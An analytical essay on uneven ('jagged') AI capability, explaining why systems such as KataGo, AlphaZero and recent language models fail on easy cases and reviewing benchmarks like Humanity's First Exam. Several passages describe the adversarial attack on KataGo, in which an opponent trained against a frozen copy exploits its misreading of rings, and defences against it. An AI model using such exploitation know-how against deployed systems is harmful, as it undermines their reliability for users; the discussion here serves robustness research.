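In self-play, the program's own choices determine which positions it learns from, whereas a weather model's forecasts do not affect which storms end up in its training data. If a position arises only after ten moves that the program would each make 5% of the time, it will come up about once in 10 trillion games. If training then lowers the chance of each move to 1%, the position becomes about 10 million times rarer. More self-play may therefore do very little to fill the gap.

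The best test of this explanation comes from chess. AlphaZero misjudged nearly all the fortresses until the researchers started half its self-play games from such positions. OpenAI Five's trouble with teams that avoided fights also fits the explanation, and KataGo's trouble with rings probably does too.

### Which gaps would more data close?

The explanations make different predictions about what will help.

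| Cause | More data of the same kind | A larger model | More direct remedy | Cases that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare or missing cases | Helps if the cases sometimes occur | May help with rare cases, but not with missing ones | Add the missing cases or give rare ones more weight | Withheld storms; probably some false matches of faces from underrepresented groups |
| Data that fit several rules | Does not help if the new data fit the same rules | Not reliably | Collect data on which the rules disagree | Stars and moons; copies of one image classifier |
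| Predictive patterns that fail elsewhere | Usually does not help | Not reliably | Break the pattern in the training data | Invisible changes to images; clues to the hospital; the opponent's paddle in Pong |
| A partial procedure | May help, but did not reliably do so at the cutoffs | Unknown | Train the intermediate steps and feed them into the answer | The two-layer task; probably the 15-puzzle |
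| Self-play that avoids some positions | More self-play helps little | Not by itself | Choose starting positions or add different opponents | Chess fortresses; OpenAI Five; probably KataGo |

Giving rare cases more weight cannot help when the data contains none. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest using physics-based models to generate stronger storms, though nobody yet knows how well an AI model would learn from them.

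Evidence about larger models is more limited. D'Amour and colleagues tested a larger image network that had first been trained on about 300 million pictures. It handled altered images better, but the differences between copies did not shrink on every test. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) predicts that a larger model trained on the same narrow objective will still have uneven abilities. This is weak support, because the prediction depends on the assumption that each ability improves according to its share of the training updates, and the paper reports no experiments.

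Several causes can affect the same system. An X-ray network may have seen few elderly patients with a certain disease and also rely on details in the image that reveal which hospital it came from. Adding more of these patients from the same hospital to the training data would address only the first problem. The failures of Knight Capital's router and the selling program of 2010 do not belong in the table, because people wrote the rules for both systems by hand.

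KataGo's weakness may have two of these causes. Self-play would explain why it encountered so few rings, but not why it evaluated them so badly when they appeared. David Wu's first guess was that KataGo counts liberties by a method that fails on rings. If so, that method is a partial procedure, and training on rings would teach KataGo to handle those examples but might not replace the method. This could be why attackers kept finding new rings that worked.

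## What the cases show about generalisation

KataGo evaluates most positions better than any professional, yet misreads a ring of stones that an amateur reads correctly. Some people conclude from such failures that the system lacks a concept that humans have. Others conclude that making a system more capable does not by itself make it robust, or that general-purpose AI models will have the same weakness. These arguments rest on different assumptions, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

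### Does an easy failure show a missing concept?

The simplest argument is that the system does not grasp the concept because it fails on an easy case, and anyone who grasps a concept can handle its easy cases.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute makes a similar case about language models in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026). She points out that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar tasks, but a language model's does not. In one of her examples, researchers at Apple added an irrelevant detail to a school maths problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, whatever their size, but a model that subtracts the small ones gets 185. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way.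 Those models were much weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

Mitchell leaves open whether language models have an internal model of the world, and argues that if they do, it is unlike ours. This conclusion is milder than "lacks the concept". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that a network learns a model of the world when it learns to predict text. More recently, though, he has said that these systems "generalize dramatically worse than people".

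These systems may lack the general understanding that Mitchell, David Krakauer and John Krakauer described in a 2025 paper. They distinguish having many separate capabilities from using a few general ideas to solve many problems. A physicist who understands the inverse square law can apply it to gravity, electric charge and sound without learning each from scratch. A system that needs separate practice for every case may have the same range of skills, but on this view it lacks the understanding that connects them.

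One objection is that "easy" means easy for people. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as walking, and left them bad at chess, even though walking is hard for computers and chess is easy. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that the human brain is still general, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything a computer could. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with realistic limits on all three, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

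That dispute is about how many tasks a mind can learn, but KataGo fails within a task it has learned. The rule for capturing a ring of stones is the same as for any other group, so a player who understands capture should apply it to both.

### Human experts also fail on unfamiliar cases

A system can also fail because it does not use knowledge it has. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence (what a speaker knows about a language) from performance (how the speaker uses it on a given occasion). For example, someone who gets lost partway through a long sentence still knows the grammar.

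*Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) gives many examples of people failing to use what they know. In a 1980 experiment, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also kill healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Participants had already read about a general who had to capture a fortress whose roads were mined to explode under a large force, so he sent small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. When the story was part of a memory task, only 3 of 15 people solved the tumour problem. In another version, the experimenters told participants to use the story as a hint, and all of them solved it.

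Kilov argues that experts' skills are narrow and often fail when conditions change. These are some of the studies he cites, classified here by whether they show brittleness.

| Experts | What changed | Result | Is it brittle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess players remembering positions | The pieces stood at random | Most of the experts' advantage disappeared | No, because random positions lack the patterns that experts know |
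| Bridge players | The researchers changed the rules arbitrarily | The more expert the player, the harder it was to adapt | No, because the rules matter |
| Accountants | A new tax law replaced an old one | Experts struggled more than novices | No, because the law matters |
| Radiologists | They searched pictures such as *Where's Waldo?* | They did no better than non-experts | No, because it is a different task |
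| Surgeons | They used a virtual reality simulator of keyhole surgery | Years of practice did not predict their scores | Possibly, if the simulator was realistic |
| Chess players solving puzzles | Four puzzles with one solution pattern came before a fifth with a better solution | Experts reused the pattern, while less experienced players found the better solution | Yes, though the effect may be small |

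Kilov argues that harder tasks leave less room for error, so the skills they require become more specialised. Magnus Carlsen could beat Kilov with any chess opening, but he could not use just any opening to beat an opponent of his own strength. Kilov thinks experts seem flexible mostly because they have already seen so many variations. He concludes that if we call human expertise intelligent, we should be willing to say the same of an AI system made up of millions of specialised parts.

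This evidence refutes the premise that anyone who grasps a concept will handle every easy case of it. It does not show that experts are as brittle as KataGo, because most of these studies either changed the task in ways that would matter to any competent person or tested a different skill. The chess puzzles are the closest match, but the experts missed a better solution, whereas KataGo's mistake turns a won game into a lost one.

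The comparison with people is also unfair because KataGo's attackers trained an opponent against a frozen copy that could not learn from its defeats, and no human player has ever faced this. If someone could play a million games against a grandmaster who forgot each one, they might well find a strange way to win. Optical illusions are perhaps the closest human equivalent. People discovered them by experimenting on a visual system that varies little between people, and many still work on those who know the trick.

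The researchers found KataGo's flaw by using a frozen copy of the program, but this does not explain why the flaw exists. Kellin Pelrine later exploited the same flaw by hand, and amateurs avoid the mistake without special training. People may still have equally serious flaws that nobody has looked for in this way.

### A hint or a lesson

The argument depends mainly on the premise that anyone who grasps a concept will handle the easy cases. Gick and Holyoak's experiment suggests that someone who grasps a concept can apply it once something draws their attention to it. This weaker premise is easier to defend. Someone who lacks the concept would need to be taught it, since a hint would not be enough.

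KataGo cannot use verbal hints, but extra search gives it a chance to correct an initial misjudgement. In five positions that it had lost, even a billion visits did not lead it to a winning move. Training on some rings improved its evaluation of many others, but attackers kept finding rings that it still misjudged. KataGo's concept of capture therefore seems much narrower than a person's, though it is too strong to say that it lacks the concept. There is stronger evidence that AlphaZero lacks a concept of chess fortresses, because it solved only 2 of the 17 Penrose positions after training on all the other kinds of position.

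A good test would be to train a system on a few examples of the case it fails on, then test it on examples that differ in every way that should not matter. For rings, these are size, shape, place on the board and the stones inside. If training on a few examples fixed nearly all the other failures, the system probably had most of the concept already and was not applying it. If each new shape needed its own training, the system had learned a collection of shapes rather than the concept.

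### Why Go looked like a favourable case

Wang and colleagues conclude from their attack on KataGo that greater capability is not enough to make a system robust, and that developers will have to work on robustness directly. This conclusion does not depend on what the program understands. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They argue that if a program that is superhuman by a wide margin is still vulnerable in a domain that favours robustness, many other systems probably are too.

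There were good reasons to think that Go favours robustness. A Go program trains against an opponent that is trying to win, so self-play should find and remove any weakness that is easy to exploit. The program also uses search to check its initial evaluation before it moves.

There is also a theoretical reason. Some idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, these strategies have zero exploitability. In one such method, fictitious play, each player chooses the best reply to the opponent's average play so far. In rock-paper-scissors, a player whose opponent has mostly shown rock will show paper, and once paper has become common enough, the opponent will switch to scissors. The players keep changing their moves, but the share of rock, paper and scissors in each player's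 past moves approaches a third.

KataGo's training only loosely follows this ideal. It does not compute a best reply to the average of all its past play, and it sees only a tiny fraction of the possible positions. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for KataGo, though it helps explain why researchers hoped self-play would make systems robust.

In 2020, Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues gave another reason for optimism, arguing that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger. If so, cycles should be rare at KataGo's level. The cycle formed by KataGo, the cyclic adversary and human amateurs includes very weak players, so they could still be right about games in which both sides play well.

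An attacker in Go also has an advantage, because they can practise on a frozen copy of the program and may need it to make only one big mistake. Generalising from Go to other systems is therefore less certain than Wang and colleagues suggest, at least where an attacker cannot practise on a copy.

### What the defences do and do not rebut

A common reply is that KataGo's defences made attacks require more compute, and that nobody has tried training it against a large and varied population of opponents. This is a good argument against the claim that Go programs can never be robust. It does not rebut the narrower claim by Wang and colleagues that robustness takes dedicated effort, because these defences are examples of such effort.

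If training against varied opponents made KataGo stronger in ordinary games as well as harder to exploit, developers might adopt it just to improve playing strength, and the program would become more robust as a result. But in the one experiment that mixed games against an adversary into KataGo's training, its ordinary play became slightly weaker.

The answer also depends on whether researchers measure the compute needed for an attack in absolute terms or relative to the victim's training compute. Suppose an adversary always needs 10% of its victim's training compute. Attacking a program trained with ten times as much compute would then take ten times as much compute. The program would be safer from an attacker with a fixed compute budget, but not from one whose budget grew at the same rate as the developer's.

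KataGo alone shows that capability does not guarantee robustness, because it is a superhuman program that loses to a novice-level one. The wider claim about other systems depends on whether Go is a favourable case. Neither claim means that capability contributes nothing to robustness.

To measure how much capability contributes to robustness, researchers could train a series of Go programs by the same method, each stronger than the last and none with a special defence, then train a new adversary against each program with the same budget. If the adversaries won less often against the stronger programs, capability would be adding some robustness. The closest existing evidence suggests the opposite. In experiments by Tseng and colleagues, two networks lost more often to the original cyclic adversary as they became stronger. But that adversary was trained to attack a different program, and a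 new one trained against each network might have given a different result.

### From narrow systems to general-purpose models

The argument that the same lesson applies to general-purpose models has three premises:

- Narrow systems can fail on easy cases because training rewards a low average error, which a network can achieve without learning a rule that covers every case.
- General-purpose models are also neural networks that learn largely from examples and scores.
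- Training on a wide range of tasks does not remove the gaps.

If all three are true, a general-purpose model can be superhuman at some tasks and still fail on easy ones, and its average score will not show this. In 2023, Wang and colleagues added that language models were at the time still worse than people at many tasks, so there was little reason to expect them to be more robust than KataGo.

Language models have improved enormously since then. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which includes the original, and verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A person who could do this could easily count the coffee mugs in a picture.

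### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built a test of questions that are easy for people. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test has 544 questions, in 136 families of four closely related questions. According to Rojas's *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (2026), 316 include an image and 228 are text only.

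Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, including the leading ones from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and some smaller, faster ones. They scored the models in three main ways:

| What the model has to do | Result for the five best models |
|---|---|
| Answer a question correctly on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Answer correctly at least once in four tries | 100% |
| Answer all four questions in a family correctly on every try | 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8% |

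The gap between the last two rows, which count whole families, ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model to 80.1 for the least consistent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest for consistency, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, according to Rojas's *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (2026). Even GPT-6.2 Astra fell short on about 10 of the 136 families.

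Four tries at each of four questions make 16 answers. If a model gets each answer right with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all 16 right is

p^16

This is 52% for p = 0.96 and 72% for p = 0.98. The five best models averaged 85.8%, well above both figures. Random errors alone would have affected more families, so these models' errors must be concentrated in some of them.

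By the same formula, a person who made a random slip in one answer out of 100 would get all 16 right about 85% of the time, roughly the same as the best models. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that a majority of people can do, which is a much lower bar than 16 correct answers in a row. The scores therefore do not show that the best models are less consistent than a careful person.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Rojas reports that 31% came from misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% from miscounting objects. Images appeared in 58% of the questions, so the models must have got these wrong at least about twice as often as the others. Extra reasoning time helped far less with visual tasks than with text. Similarly, when KataGo misjudged a ring at first, extra search often failed to correct the error.

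The third row of the table is also relevant to whether these models lack a concept. The best models answered each question correctly at least once in four tries. Guessing is unlikely to explain this, because someone choosing at random among five plausible numbers would get a given question right within four tries only 59% of the time. For most of these questions, the models seem to have had the ability they needed but did not use it reliably.

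### A test designed to find faults

The questions are not a fair sample of what people ask. In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues gave candidate questions to five earlier models and kept only those that at least one model got wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd. This selection raises the error rate compared with ordinary easy questions. But because the filter relied on earlier models, it could miss weaknesses that appeared only in later ones.

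In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate reliability. A test that represents normal use may uncover fewer new faults but gives better evidence of how often the system will fail its users. *Humanity's First Exam*, which was designed to find faults, shows that leading models still make elementary mistakes, but users will not necessarily see the 2% to 4% error rate found on its questions. A lawyer who only summarises text would probably see fewer such errors than a shopkeeper who counts stock from photographs.

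A test that rewords existing questions gives similar results. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measured how often models got a question right in every wording, and how often in at least one. Ordinary accuracy always falls between the two. These are the median results for about 20 models:

| Benchmark | Right in every wording | Ordinary accuracy | Right in at least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
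| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 77.8% | 93.8% | 97.8% |
| Harder maths problems (MATH-500) | 68.9% | 84.0% | 93.4% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 46.1% | 70.6% | 87.2% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 18.5% | 49.3% | 76.6% |

Many of these models were probably small, since their median accuracy on a test of obscure facts was only 2.9%. The gaps are therefore weak evidence about the best models. The study is still relevant to Mitchell's worry that models do well on benchmarks because they have seen the questions before. GPT-4, for instance, did much worse on programming problems published after its training data ended. In the rewording study, the published wording neither systematically helped nor hurt the models, although they should have done unusually well on it if they had simply memorised it.

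### From simple errors to taste and judgement

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, has written about this unevenness for several years. In April 2025, he called the best models of the time "Jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence; quoted in Willison, 2025). He meant that they were superhuman in some areas but so unreliable that it often took a human expert to find out where they worked. That December, he wrote in *The Shape of AI* that models were very good at hard mathematics but still bad at fairly simple visual puzzles and at running a vending machine.

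By November 2026, Mollick's description had changed. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) reports on tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Mollick defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and he thinks the model has almost reached it. He thinks its gaps are no longer simple errors or made-up facts.

In one test, Mollick asked the model to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, and it produced one with six games on the first try. In another, he asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. The model researched the course, wrote about 35 major works and built a website. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was joyless. After he complained, the model produced a children's game about ringing bells. It also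 wrote confident interpretations of poems that did not take account of what Auden had said about them. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but identified none of them on its own.

Mollick wonders whether these were weaknesses in the model, differences in taste or his own failure to say what he wanted. A teacher might also have produced a dull first draft from the same instructions. Such gaps are harder to call brittle than KataGo's loss of a ring, because here there is no agreed right answer.

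Mollick's account and *Humanity's First Exam*, which came out two weeks later and found plenty of simple errors, can both be right. Mollick gave one model a few large tasks, mostly in writing and code, and judged the results himself. A model that got 3% of easy questions wrong would still have about a 74% chance of getting ten in a row right. Kelly and colleagues asked many small questions repeatedly, mostly with images, which is a much better way to find occasional errors. Simple errors still occur, but they have become rare enough that a user may not notice them.

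### Does breadth close the gaps?

There are good reasons to expect broad training to help. A model trained on many kinds of task has seen more of the rare cases, and it can often work round a weakness in ways a narrow system cannot. Unlike KataGo, for example, it can read a warning about the weakness or write a program to check its own answer.

A model may have these options and not use them. The AI tool that built a chess practice app for Mineault and colleagues kept producing illegal positions, although it had already loaded software that could check them. Mineault and colleagues attribute such failures to missing training data. Text records what people did, but much less of how they monitored themselves, noticed mistakes and changed their approach. If they are right, more data of the same kind would help less than data on how people think while they work.

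Mineault and colleagues also studied how success falls as tasks get longer, measuring length by the time a person would need. If a model has the same chance h of failing in each minute of work, its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = e^(−h·t)

Let t80 and t50 be the lengths of task that it completes 80% and 50% of the time. Then

t80 / t50 = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had ratios of about this size. From GPT-4 onwards, the ratio has been about 0.2, and for people it is about 0.04. A lower ratio means that success declines more slowly on very long tasks, as one would expect of someone who notices and corrects mistakes. If the curves follow a Weibull distribution, a common statistical form, a system with a ratio of 0.2 would complete about 3% of tasks ten times as long as t50, and one with a ratio of 0.04 would complete about 21%.

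Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, t50 rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours, a factor of 240, while the ratio hardly changed. Mineault and colleagues conclude that models make fewer errors per step but have not become better at recovering from them. They may be right, but a group of people with different skill levels would also produce a low ratio, because the most skilled would still complete the longest tasks. Reliability on tasks of any fixed length has also improved greatly. With a ratio of 0.2, GPT-4 completed 80% of tasks lasting just under a minute, and Mythos completed 80% of those lasting just over three hours.

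Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) suggest in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* that better models are more uneven. They asked models for as many different ideas as possible on each of 155 scientific questions, and the number of ideas varied more from question to question for the stronger models. But the test stopped at the first repetitive or incoherent idea, and that rule alone would produce much of the pattern. If each new idea passes with probability q, the average number of ideas is q / (1 − q) and the standard deviation is √q / (1 − q). These are almost equal when q is close to 1, so a model with a higher average would vary more even if it were equally good at every question. The models were also old by late 2026, and the strongest included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

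In the same study, models had different strengths, so combining several gave more ideas than any single model. Combining models may help less with reliability, because someone still has to pick the right answer when the models disagree.

The argument for applying the lesson to general-purpose models depends most on the premise that broad training does not remove the gaps, and the evidence supports a limited version of that premise. Broad training has made simple failures much rarer and shifted many of the remaining gaps towards longer tasks, vision and judgement, but the best models are still less consistent than their single-try scores suggest. The evidence does not show that these models have a flaw as easy to exploit as KataGo's, because *Humanity's First Exam* repeats fixed questions and does not train an opponent against them.

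Future versions of the exam could help settle the matter. Its developers keep 432 of the 544 questions private, and until 15 December 2026 they are inviting the public to submit new everyday questions that models get wrong. The number of questions people have to try before a model fails is more informative than whether they find a failure, since they will find one as long as any exist. If that number rises sharply with each model generation, broad training is closing the gaps. If newer models pass the old questions but people find new failures just as quickly, training is only moving the gaps to other questions.
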